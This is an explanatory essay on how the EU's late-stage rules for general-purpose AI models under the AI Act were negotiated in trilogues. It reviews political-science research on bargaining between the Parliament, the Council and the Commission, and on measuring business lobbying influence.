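# How Industry Influence Shaped the European Union's Late-Stage Rules for General-Purpose AI Models

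## Background: the AI Act, general-purpose models and how EU laws are negotiated

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 to regulate the uses of AI, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses. The proposal put no duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models behind products such as ChatGPT. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* links the later inclusion of these models to the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content.

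Lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models while amending the proposed AI Act, then rewrote them in closed negotiations that ended in December 2023. The developers lobbied during this process, and the final duties differ from those the European Parliament had asked for. The timing alone does not show how much lobbying contributed to that difference, because governments, officials and members of the Parliament had their own reasons to change the text. Judging industry's influence requires knowing what the rules apply to and who could change them at each stage.

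### What a general-purpose model is

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, such a model displays "significant generality", performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies whether the developer sells access to the model or offers it as a free download. The official text from the Council of the EU adds a rough marker of size in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles: at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and training on a large amount of data. By the time the duties began to apply in August 2025, the Commission was using a different working test, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives as more than 10^23 floating-point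 operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) of training, plus the ability to generate language.

Much of the debate in 2023 used the term "foundation model" rather than "general-purpose AI model". Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, explain the term by contrast with older machine learning, where each new task needed its own labelled data and its own model. They mention a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre but did significantly worse on similar scans from another. The developer of a foundation model trains it on an enormous body of data, and that developer or others then adapt it to many tasks. The Parliament used the term in its 2023 text, but the final Act refers only to general-purpose AI models. This change matters when comparing drafts, because a duty on "foundation models" may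 not apply to the same companies as a duty on "general-purpose AI models".

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and while EU legislators were still negotiating it. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. According to Gstrein and colleagues, its popularity surprised the legislators and started a debate about whether general-purpose AI needed its own rules.

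The resulting rules have two tiers. Every provider, meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The recitals give examples such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier once its training has used 10^25 FLOP, which the European Commission estimates would cost tens of millions of euros. A provider can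 argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Upper-tier providers get no open-source exemption and must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

### Regulating the model and regulating its use

Suppose a software company pays for access to a large language model and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Use-level rules depend on what the tool is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the high-risk uses, so the company would have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements would not apply if the tool used the same model to suggest recipes. Model-level rules apply to the developer of the language model, whether the model is used to rank applicants or suggest recipes.

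One argument for extending the rules back to the model's developer is that the company selling the hiring tool may know little about the model's weaknesses. It can test how the tool ranks people, but it did not choose the training data. The Act's recitals give this as a reason for the documentation duties, since downstream companies need to understand the model well to build it into their products and meet their own legal obligations. A bias in the model can also turn up in every hiring tool built on it, so it makes some sense to look for it once, at the source. Gstrein and colleagues attribute this thinking to the Parliament, drawing on an account by Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members. They add that the Act sorts AI into levels of risk by purpose, which is difficult for a general-purpose model because it has no particular purpose.

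The opposing argument is that a model doesn't reject applicants until someone uses it to screen them. Much of the danger depends on how a company deploys the model, which its developer may be unable to foresee. After the Act passed, the European Commission still described how to divide measures between the model and the finished system as an important open question.

The level at which lawmakers regulate also determines who bears the cost of compliance. Use-level rules spread it over the many firms that build and deploy AI products. Model-level rules place it on the model developers, and the Commission counts only a handful of companies developing models with systemic risk. Those companies therefore had an obvious interest in which level lawmakers chose, but that interest is not evidence that they caused the outcome.

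The two sets of rules now also apply from different dates. The developer in the example has had duties since 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply a year later, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI used in employment among the delayed categories. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, so the maker of the hiring tool has until then to comply.

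### The three institutions

Most EU laws begin with a proposal from the Commission, which the Council and the Parliament can each amend. The law passes only if both approve an identical text. The treaties allow up to three rounds of examination, called readings, but more than 85 per cent of laws pass at the first reading or the start of the second, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The Commission also takes part in the negotiations, and under the AI Act it supervises the developers of general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office.

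The Council of the European Union ("the Council") consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Some accounts of the AI Act confuse it with the European Council, where heads of state or government set the EU's general priorities but do not vote on legislation. In the Council, a working party of national experts reviews a proposal first, and the member states' ambassadors then take up the politically sensitive points in a committee known as Coreper. One government holds the Council presidency for six months at a time and runs this work. Sweden held it in the first half of 2023 and Spain in the second.

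The Council decides on laws like the AI Act by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, an abstention counts as a vote against, and a minority that blocks a law on population grounds must include at least four governments. Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the governments that challenged the Parliament's approach in autumn 2023. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population, but they would have needed a fourth government, of any size, to block the law.

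Members of the Parliament are directly elected, sit in political groups and do most of their legislative work in committees. For each law, the responsible committee appoints a member as rapporteur, who drafts the committee's position and later leads the negotiations. The other groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the proposal on their behalf. The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the AI Act, and it had two rapporteurs. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on the December 2023 deal, names them as Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew.

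### How a trilogue works

A trilogue is a closed meeting in which negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on the text of a law. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which developed in the 1990s. *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* (Dionigi and Koop, 2017) calls them the standard operating procedure for reaching agreement. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, counts 973 trilogues in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term. Of the 415 laws concluded in that term, 118 needed no trilogue, and the other 297 averaged just over three each.

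Before talks begin, the Parliament and the Council each adopt a mandate, the position from which their negotiators start. The Council's mandate is often a "general approach", a text that ministers approve. The Council adopted one for the AI Act in December 2022. In the Parliament, the two committees backed a draft mandate on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its mandate on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the first trilogue was scheduled for that evening.

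The rapporteur leads the Parliament's team, the committee's chair or a vice-chair presides over it, and the shadow rapporteurs attend. The Council presidency negotiates for all 27 governments and reports back to them after each meeting. The Parliament and the Council take turns hosting, and the host chairs the meeting. The Commission's formal role is to bring the two sides together, though Del Monte cites one expert's view that it often acts more like a negotiator defending its own draft.

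Most of the work happens outside these political meetings. Staff from the three institutions hold technical meetings, where they settle what they can in the text and leave the disputed points to the politicians. The Parliament and the Council also hold bilateral contacts alongside both kinds of meeting. Del Monte notes that the line between technical and political questions is not always clear. In the rules for general-purpose models, for example, a definition or a computing threshold looks like a matter for specialists, but it can decide which companies have to comply.

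The negotiators all work from a four-column document. According to the article *Transparency and trilogues*, the first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position and the Council's position. The fourth holds compromises that one of the institutions has suggested or that the negotiators regard as agreed, and the three secretariats update it as talks go on. The Commission's column contained no duties on foundation models because its 2021 proposal had none. A late change to the text appears as a difference between the fourth column and the Parliament's and Council's positions, but the document does not record who asked for it.

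Outsiders seldom see the fourth column while they could still influence the outcome. In 2015 Emilio De Capitani asked the Parliament for the tables from a group of ongoing negotiations. He received five in full and two with parts withheld, and went to court over the missing parts. In 2018 the EU's General Court held that trilogues are part of the legislative process, and that an institution may refuse access only after examining the individual request and showing a specific, foreseeable risk to its decision-making. Del Monte reports that the documents nevertheless remain scattered across databases and that the institutions still do not publish them early on their own initiative.

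Each institution must approve the provisional deal that the negotiators reach. In the Parliament, the responsible committee takes a single vote on the whole text before the plenary decides. Members may still propose amendments in plenary, but any amendment that passes reopens the negotiation with the Council, and the General Court observed that most trilogue deals go through without substantial change. The AI Act followed the usual course. The European Parliament's release *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved the Act on 21 May. Anyone who wanted different duties for model developers therefore had to get them while the negotiators were still working on the text.

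### What "late-stage" covers

"Late-stage" here means the six months from the Parliament's mandate of 14 June 2023 to the political deal of 8 December 2023, which negotiators reached after a 36-hour session. The period starts in June 2023 because all three institutions then had a written position, so readers can measure any later change against a known text. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* dates the other two institutions' positions to April 2021 and December 2022. The period excludes the earlier lobbying that shaped the mandates themselves.

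The Act left many questions open when it was adopted. It requires providers in the upper tier to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. The Digital Omnibus then reopened the Act for amendment. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, much weaker support than the original Act had received. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand information from model providers, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

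| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, without duties for developers of general-purpose models | Gstrein and colleagues; Smuha |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its mandate | Chambers |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its mandate and trilogues begin | IAPP |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political deal | Gstrein and colleagues |
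| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | The Parliament and then the Council approve the Act | Gstrein and colleagues |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Smuha |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force | National Law Review |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers | Wilson Sonsini |

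## What research has found about bargaining in trilogues

Trilogues leave few public records. Egendal (2025), in *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*, doubts that anyone takes official minutes, and there is no public record of the technical meetings where staff settle much of the wording. Researchers have therefore either compared the institutions' opening positions with the final law or interviewed participants and people trying to find out what happened. Comparing texts shows whose wording survived but not why, and the explanations given in interviews come from people with an interest in how the negotiations are portrayed.

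If research shows that closed talks usually favour the Council over the Parliament, an observer should expect some retreat from the Parliament's AI Act text on foundation models, even without lobbying. If it shows that they usually favour companies over other outsiders, lobbying is initially a more plausible explanation for that retreat.

### The Parliament and the Council

An early study, *Reconsidering the European Parliament's Legislative Influence* (Häge and Kaeding, 2007), suggested that informal talks help the Parliament. It compared two transport directives that the Commission proposed on the same day in October 2003. The Parliament and the Council settled the first, which created a Europe-wide driving licence, in informal talks. The second, on enforcing limits on driving time, went to conciliation, the last formal stage, in which delegations from the two institutions negotiate a joint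 text. The same parliamentary committee, Council working party and ministers dealt with both laws, so differences in personnel or politics could not easily explain a difference in results.

Häge and Kaeding tracked each of the Parliament's amendments. In the informal case, 31 of 93 (33 per cent) made it into the law entirely or mostly, compared with 12 of 50 (24 per cent) in the conciliation case. The Council rejected about 54 per cent outright in both cases.

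The advantage of informal talks disappears if amendments that succeeded only in part also count. The figures then become 41 of 93 and 23 of 50. Even the original gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Häge and Kaeding acknowledge that much depends on which amendments count as successful, and they had no way to weigh a minor amendment against one that changed the substance of the law.

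In their model, the more patient institution has more bargaining power. When informal talks fail, the law moves towards conciliation, which is a greater burden for the Council because its deputy ambassadors oversee dozens of working groups, while the Parliament spreads its work over some twenty committees with their own staff. The Council therefore makes concessions to get an early deal. On this account, secrecy does not help the Parliament, because a Council in a hurry would make the same concessions in an open meeting.

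No law has gone to conciliation since the parliamentary term that ended in 2014, so that threat has faded. But deadlines still make negotiators impatient. In 37 of Egendal's interviews, people mentioned pressure to finish before a Council presidency or a parliamentary term ended. The AI Act negotiators faced both deadlines, because Spain's presidency ended on 31 December 2023 and the Parliament had elections the following June. Since both sides were in a hurry, patience doesn't clearly predict which would concede.

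Egendal reviewed 100 articles on trilogues and concluded that the final compromise is on average closer to what the Council wanted than to what the Parliament wanted. Researchers disagree about whether trilogues have reduced or increased the Council's advantage. Broniecki argued in 2019 that the Parliament does better in trilogues than in the formal procedure because the Council can see less of the Parliament's internal workings.

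Trilogues usually end closer to the Council's position than to the Parliament's. If the AI Act's final duties on model developers are weaker than the Parliament's version and closer to the Council's, that alone does not show industry influence. Showing it would take further evidence, such as a change that weakened the duties more than the Council's own mandate did, or signs that companies had influenced the governments' positions in the first place.

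Disagreement inside an institution can also affect its bargaining position. A negotiator gains leverage by saying that the institution's members will never accept a proposal, a tactic political scientists call "tied hands". Haag (2022), in *Bargaining power in informal trilogues*, reasoned that this claim is believable when members agree so closely that they will not consider an alternative, or when they are so divided that their mandate is a fragile compromise which any change could break. Haag measured success by how little editing it took to turn an institution's mandate into the final law, and found the expected pattern for the Parliament but not for the Council.

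The Parliament's large majority for its AI Act mandate looks like the first of these situations, but the vote was on the entire Act and doesn't show how firmly members would have defended the rules on foundation models. In the Council, the objections from France, Germany and Italy may have given the Spanish presidency a reason to say that it had little room to compromise, though Haag's results give no general reason to expect that to work. The more direct source of leverage was that those three governments needed only one more to block the law.

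### The Commission and the origins of the text

Häge and Kaeding treated the Commission as practically irrelevant once trilogues begin, since it would usually rather have an amended law than none. Other researchers worried that direct contact between the Parliament and the Council lets them rewrite the Commission's proposals more freely. In *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, Laloux tested this on 1,192 laws from 1999 to 2016. Laloux counted the word-level edits needed to turn each proposal into the final law and adjusted the count for length to give a score from 0 to 1.

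Laloux found that trilogues had not weakened the Commission's hold on its proposals. Laws that came out of informal deals scored 0.12 higher than laws passed without either an informal deal or conciliation, but that comparison group's average was pulled down by uncontested laws, which made up 19 per cent of all the laws. The Parliament and the Council had nothing to negotiate about in these cases and barely changed the Commission's text. Once Laloux put these laws in a separate category, informal deals scored 0.04 lower than contested laws that went through the formal second reading. Laloux suggests that the Commission either kept its influence when talks became informal or had little influence to lose, but the data cannot separate these explanations.

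Egendal argues that researchers should treat the Commission as a negotiator and not merely as a broker, since it has its own mandate and its own internal procedure for approving changes. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no text on general-purpose models for it to defend, but it could still have shaped those rules by drafting compromises or backing one side. A late change to the Act could therefore have come from the Commission as well as from governments, members of the Parliament or companies.

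In the draft paper *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, Laloux and Delreux asked where the words of EU laws come from. They studied 278 laws negotiated in trilogues between December 2012 and December 2018. From each law they removed the words that appeared in the Commission's proposal, then those in the Parliament's or the Council's mandate, and attributed the rest to the trilogues.

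On average, 63 per cent of the words in the final laws came from the Commission's proposal, 33 per cent from the negotiating mandates of Parliament and the Council, and 4 per cent from the trilogues. Most of the words from the mandates appeared in both. Laloux and Delreux conclude that negotiators mainly combine positions the institutions have already approved rather than invent new ones, and that critics should be less concerned about secret lawmaking.

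I'd be tempted to read a lot into a figure like 4 per cent, but it says little about importance.

Egendal, who reports the same split from the published version, points out that the small trilogue share may contain the most crucial or controversial parts of a law. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only one sentence long, but it largely determines which companies face the upper-tier duties.

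The method also misses deletions. If negotiators strike a duty out of the Parliament's text, no new words appear in the law, so the count attributes nothing to the trilogue. This matters because Laloux and Delreux themselves suggest that the Council, which needs a larger majority to agree, tends to refuse new text more than it adds its own. Anyone looking for softened rules has to compare what each clause requires of a company, because counting words will miss much of the softening.

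### What happens around the meetings

Egendal interviewed more than sixty negotiators and staff from the three institutions and did fieldwork inside the Parliament, including sitting in on several trilogues. Participants regard the trilogue itself as a formal occasion. Much of the informal bargaining happens during breaks, which negotiators call so they can talk in smaller groups, and between meetings, when they prepare the compromises they later announce at the table. The last trilogue often runs until there is a deal.

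Egendal found a surprising amount of real negotiation at the technical level after politicians had announced an agreement, in addition to the expected legal editing and translation.

The AI Act's calendar left plenty of room for this kind of work. Egendal lists political trilogues on 14 June, 18 July, 2 to 3 October, 24 October and 6 to 8 December 2023, followed by technical meetings in January 2024. By comparison, the Nature Restoration Law, negotiated in the same period, needed three political trilogues, and its follow-up meetings took place within five days of the deal. Six weeks passed between the fourth and fifth AI Act trilogues. Any change of position in those weeks happened in technical meetings, in bilateral contacts or inside the institutions, where it is hardest to document. Because technical meetings continued in January, the deal of 8 December and the text Parliament approved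 in March 2024 need to be compared separately.

### Who gets in from outside

The most detailed evidence on outsiders comes from Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning (2021), in *Organized interests and trilogues in a post-regulatory era of EU policy-making*. They conducted 100 interviews between September 2017 and January 2019, 55 with insiders from the Parliament, the Council and the member states' missions in Brussels, and 45 with outsiders. They describe a database of 42 civil society organisations, but their table of interviewees lists 38: 20 business associations, 16 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and two trade unions. They therefore count industry groups as part of civil society.

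Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning found close ties between insiders and outsiders in trilogues, as they had expected, despite the talks' public image of seclusion. The four-column document circulates freely among people with the right contacts in Brussels. So many people attend or prepare trilogues that it is nearly impossible to keep information from getting out. One assistant to a member of the Parliament described calls from lobbyists in the hours after each meeting. Larger NGOs told the researchers that nothing in the talks surprised them, and small ones could also get information if they had something to offer in return.

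The Parliament was the most open of the three institutions, both to business groups and to NGOs. The Council shared less information, and shared it more readily with business. But the largest difference in access was between organisations with an office in Brussels and those without one.

Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning also coded what their interviewees said about access and impact. The table gives the number of statements they classed as "strong", out of all those of that kind.

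| | Business groups | NGOs |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the Council | 28 of 38 | 14 of 31 |
| Access to the Parliament | 43 of 64 | 30 of 45 |
| Perceived impact on the Council | 3 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Perceived impact on the Parliament | 3 of 22 | 13 of 24 |

Business groups had better access to the Council than NGOs did, and about the same access to the Parliament. Yet interviewees credited NGOs with strong impact far more often in both institutions. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning call this puzzling and suggest that negotiators in a closed setting look above all for political allies. NGOs make better allies, they suggest, because they are more united, while business associations often have to speak for both the leaders and the laggards of an industry.

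Caution is warranted about the lower half of the table because it records opinions about impact, and an NGO that depends on donors may be keener than an industry group to claim a success. The numbers are small and count statements rather than organisations or laws. The researchers also chose many of their outsiders from groups that had answered an official inquiry into trilogue transparency, so the sample leans towards organisations that already knew the process well.

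Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning left out individual companies, which is the largest gap when applying their work to the AI Act. They single out multinational corporations for further research because these have the most at stake in cross-border rules and the money to act on those interests. Most developers of the most capable AI models are companies of that kind, so the finding that trade associations seldom had strong impact can't be assumed to apply to them.

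Earlier work suggests the opposite. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning (2019), in *In the Shadow of Public Opinion*, describe a case study by Andlovic and Lehmann of the law that brought aviation into the EU's emissions trading scheme. Industry groups lobbied individual members of the Parliament from the countries that seemed most affected, and those members later played an important part in the last stages of the trilogues. Andlovic and Lehmann concluded that business adapts better than other groups to secluded talks. Their study covers only one law, but it is worth checking whether companies also worked through sympathetic politicians in the AI Act trilogues.

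#### Reverse lobbying

In reverse lobbying, an institution asks an outside group to press another institution. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning collected 55 examples involving the three institutions in their 2021 study. The Parliament made the request in 35 of them, most often asking NGOs to put pressure on the Council. One NGO told them, "I was almost negotiating for the negotiator in one case".

Governments also used outside groups to influence the Parliament. The few examples from the Council side involved business groups more often than any other kind. An official at one country's mission said that it used companies and NGOs in this way, including during trilogues. One NGO recalled being invited for a beer by a national delegation that wanted to shape the NGO's approach to the Parliament.

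This makes it harder to infer influence from a record of contacts. Suppose a company writes to members of the Parliament in November 2023 and makes the same argument as the French government. The company may have persuaded the government, the government may have recruited the company, or each may have reached its view independently. The letter would look the same in all three cases, so distinguishing between them requires evidence of who approached whom, and when.

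#### Why leaks do not amount to transparency

Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning describe trilogues as permeable, meaning that insiders pass information out and outsiders pass arguments in through personal contacts. They argue that permeability cannot replace transparency. Leaks reach people who already have a network, usually because someone inside wants something in return, such as expertise or pressure on another institution. A small firm in Portugal or a university researcher in Poland has no such network and may not learn that a clause has changed until it is law.

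Leaks are also least dependable towards the end of a negotiation, when they matter most. Lobbyists said they received less and less information at that stage, as the institutions sought agreement among themselves. Because nobody has to acknowledge a leaked draft, voters and journalists cannot use it to hold a negotiator to account as they could with an official one.

### The argument over closed doors

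Defenders of closed talks first point to the time and effort that negotiating takes. Del Monte notes that these increase with the number of participants and the complexity of the law. Privacy also makes it easier to explore a trade. A negotiator for the Parliament might ask whether a narrower definition of the covered models would be acceptable in exchange for stricter testing. In a public meeting, opponents could present that tentative offer as a surrender before the other side had replied, so the negotiator would have reason to keep quiet or make speeches instead.

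Some of this case is weak. Toshkov and Rasmussen, whose work Egendal reviews, found that early agreements take longer on average than laws that follow the formal procedure, partly because no deadline applies before the first reading. Negotiators also still posture behind closed doors, and in 18 of Egendal's interviews people described the negotiations with metaphors from the theatre. Only 4 per cent of the final wording was new, and one might expect more if privacy helped negotiators find creative solutions, although that figure doesn't capture good trades between existing positions.

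Häge and Kaeding argue that secluded negotiations shift power within the Parliament to rapporteurs and a few other well-placed members, and that the Parliament gives up the openness from which it draws part of its legitimacy. Members can check their negotiators, but these checks seem weak. According to Del Monte, members challenged 20 of the 187 committee mandates for first-reading talks in the 2019 to 2024 term and failed every time. Negotiators must also report back to their committee after each trilogue, but Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, in their 2019 article, cite research showing that these reports are often perfunctory or missing.

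The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The strongest reasons for privacy apply to offers that are still being negotiated. They don't justify keeping secret, after a deal is reached, which institution proposed a clause and what it replaced. For the AI Act, secrecy after the deal is what makes industry's role so hard to establish.

### What to look for in the AI Act

Research on many different laws has found that the Council usually has the advantage and that details of the negotiations often leak, so both are reasonable starting assumptions for the AI Act. The figures on the origins of wording apply poorly to the Act, because the Commission's proposal contained no duties for model developers. Averages can also mislead about a law that drew so much attention after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the studies treat the Council as a single actor, so they offer little evidence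 about what happens when a few national governments change position during negotiations.

With those limits in mind, the research suggests four predictions that the record of the AI Act can bear out or contradict.

1. The final duties on model developers should be closer to the Council's mandate than to the Parliament's. The Council adopted its mandate in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, so the comparison also needs evidence of what governments wanted a year later. A result closer to the Parliament's text would count against the view that the closed talks hollowed out the rules.

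2. The Parliament should have held on to the commitments that the public could recognise and given way on technical detail. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning describe this as its normal practice: the team defends a small number of "red lines" and concedes points that are hard to explain to voters. In the AI Act, that would mean keeping binding duties for the most capable models while yielding on definitions, thresholds or the exact form of testing.

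3. Most of the wording on general-purpose models should come from the two mandates. If much of it is new, these rules are unusual, and the drafts from late October 2023 to January 2024 are the place to look for its authors.

4. Unpublished drafts should have reached companies and NGOs with good contacts in Brussels, and the institutions should have recruited some of them as messengers. Letters that respond to a text before its publication would be a sign of the former, and emails in which officials ask a group to contact another institution would be a sign of the latter. The flow of information should have thinned out towards the final session of 6 to 8 December, which makes the weeks before it the likelier time for outside pressure to have had an effect.

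## What research has found about business lobbying, and how to measure influence

Political scientists disagree about how to measure lobbying's influence and about how often business gets what it wants. A list of the companies that met the AI Act's negotiators would show who tried to change the text, but it is harder to show who succeeded. One large study found that business loses more often than it wins in EU lawmaking, which would make a victory for AI developers unusual.

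### Resources, access, success and influence

Resources are anything an organisation can use to sway a decision, such as money, staff or expertise. In *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, puts the digital industry's spending on lobbying the EU institutions at nearly €100 million. Access is contact with decision-makers. Success means the outcome was closer to what the organisation wanted than some stated reference point was. Influence means the organisation caused that result.

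Suppose an AI company has fifteen lobbyists in Brussels. They get an hour with a national minister and argue against compulsory outside audits of AI models, and the final law contains no such audits. The company had resources, access and success, but it had no influence on the outcome, because the governments had agreed a month before the meeting to reject audits. They thought there were too few qualified auditors, and the company had played no part in their decision. Its lobbyists could still truthfully report that they got what they asked for.

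An organisation can also have influence without visible success. It may dislike the final law but have prevented a worse one by counteracting a rival's efforts. Influence doesn't always require access, either. A government may avoid a rule because it fears a company will invest elsewhere, even if nobody from the company has asked for a meeting.

### Three ways to measure influence

The simplest method is to ask participants how much influence they or others had. Dür notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) that the answers are likely to cover every route to influence, including those that leave no documents. But the answers record perceptions. A lobbyist may exaggerate to impress the members who fund an association, or play down a victory to keep opponents from organising against the next one. In EU trade policy, NGOs and business lobbyists complain about each other's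 power. Outside experts may repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning's figures on impact in trilogues come from this kind of evidence.

Another method is to compare what each group asked for with the text of the law. This works even if all the lobbying was secret, and it can cover hundreds of groups at once. But it measures success, which may also be due to governments, public opinion or other groups pushing in the same direction. Groups also exaggerate their demands. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, point out that this makes sense for anyone who expects to bargain, so a group whose demands went largely unmet may still have got most of what it wanted. A simple count of wins can also mislead, because a company that loses on eight clauses and wins on two may be satisfied if those two determine its costs.

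Process tracing follows a single decision step by step. The researcher looks for evidence that a group made a request, that the request reached someone who could act on it, that this person then changed position, and that the change remained in the final law. At each step the researcher also considers what else could explain the evidence. The method deals with causes more directly than the other two, but the record usually has gaps, and a strict researcher may treat a missing document as proof that nothing happened. Interviewees also misremember, lobbyists like to claim an impact, and officials like to deny outside influence.

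Process tracing also lacks an agreed standard for judging influence. Dür describes a study of an oil companies' forum that succeeded in preventing an EU fund to compensate for oil pollution. The study still judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, which seems strange given that the forum got what it wanted. The amount of lobbying is also a poor measure of influence, since officials may anticipate a powerful group's opposition and never make the proposals it would oppose.

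Dür concludes that process tracing tends to understate influence while comparing demands with outcomes tends to overstate it, and recommends combining the two methods. Combining them doesn't settle what to conclude when they disagree. For a single law, it makes sense to start with the comparison, which shows the clauses where an organisation got what it wanted, and then trace how those clauses came about.

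### Evidence that business usually loses

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, compared lobbyists' demands with outcomes. They took a random sample of the laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, and kept mainly those that at least two of five major newspapers had mentioned. In 95 interviews covering 70 proposals, Commission officials identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 lobbying actors, 651 of them businesses or business associations. The 1,043 figure counts an organisation once for every issue it lobbied on, and there were 461 different organisations.

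For each issue, an official placed the actors' positions on a scale from 0 to 100, with the two most opposed groups at the ends. The official also marked the final outcome and the "reversion point", which is what would have applied if the institutions had failed to agree. In nearly all cases that was the existing situation. Dür and colleagues then calculated each actor's success on each issue:

success = |x − RP| − |x − O|

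Here x is the actor's preferred position, RP is the reversion point and O is the outcome. The vertical bars mean that each difference is counted as a distance, regardless of direction. The first part of the formula is how far the result would have been from the actor's preferred position without a deal, and the second is how far the actual outcome was from it. A positive score means the actor did better than it would have without a deal.

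One issue was a limit on car tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tightening of the existing limits, which put them at 0, the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a strict limit for all car tyres, which put them at 100. The official placed the outcome at 75. The manufacturers therefore scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

Across all the issues, business actors scored an average of −1.8 and citizen groups 25.2. Citizen groups, such as environmental or consumer groups, promote causes that are not tied to their members' jobs. The gap is about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. If a win means gaining more than five points, citizen groups won 65 per cent of the time and lost 12 per cent, while business won 39 per cent and lost 44 per cent.

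Dür and colleagues attribute this to the kind of laws the EU now makes. Business strongly supported the laws that created the single market, but most of those are in place, and the Commission now mainly proposes rules to protect consumers, workers or the environment. The Commission has an interest in getting these rules passed because new laws expand its role. Citizen groups and the Parliament usually want such rules, while business tends to prefer things as they are. Business is therefore on the defensive from the day the Commission publishes a proposal, and can often only limit its losses.

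#### When business does better

Dür and colleagues expected business to do better when lobbying groups disagreed less, and also when the Parliament had only a limited role, usually a right to be consulted. The average scores fit both expectations.

| Average success score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| High conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict between groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
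| Parliament is a full co-legislator | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament has a limited role | 23.6 | 14.1 |

The pattern held when they controlled for factors including each group's expertise, media attention and distance from the Commission's position. With these controls, business scored about 20 points below citizen groups overall. They measured conflict by how widely the groups' positions were spread on the 100-point scale. For each extra ten points of spread, business's score fell by about ten points relative to citizen groups, and at low levels of conflict there was no clear difference. Business trailed by about 24 points where the Parliament was a full co-legislator, but did about as well as citizen groups under other procedures. The comparison of procedures is a little uncertain because the article's counts of issues under each type add up to 122 rather than 112.

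Individual companies, which Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning's trilogue study left out, did almost as badly as business associations. But the extra disadvantage that came with a strong Parliament was not statistically significant for companies on their own, so it is less certain that a powerful Parliament holds back companies like Google or Microsoft.

#### How far the result can be trusted

Dür and colleagues say they measured success, not influence. Bargaining between the institutions could have produced the same laws without any lobbying, in which case the winners were just lucky. Dür and colleagues argue that luck alone would not favour one type of group so consistently. That rules out pure chance, but citizen groups might also win regularly because they happen to agree with the Commission and the Parliament. Controlling for each group's distance from all three institutions barely shrank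 the gap, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

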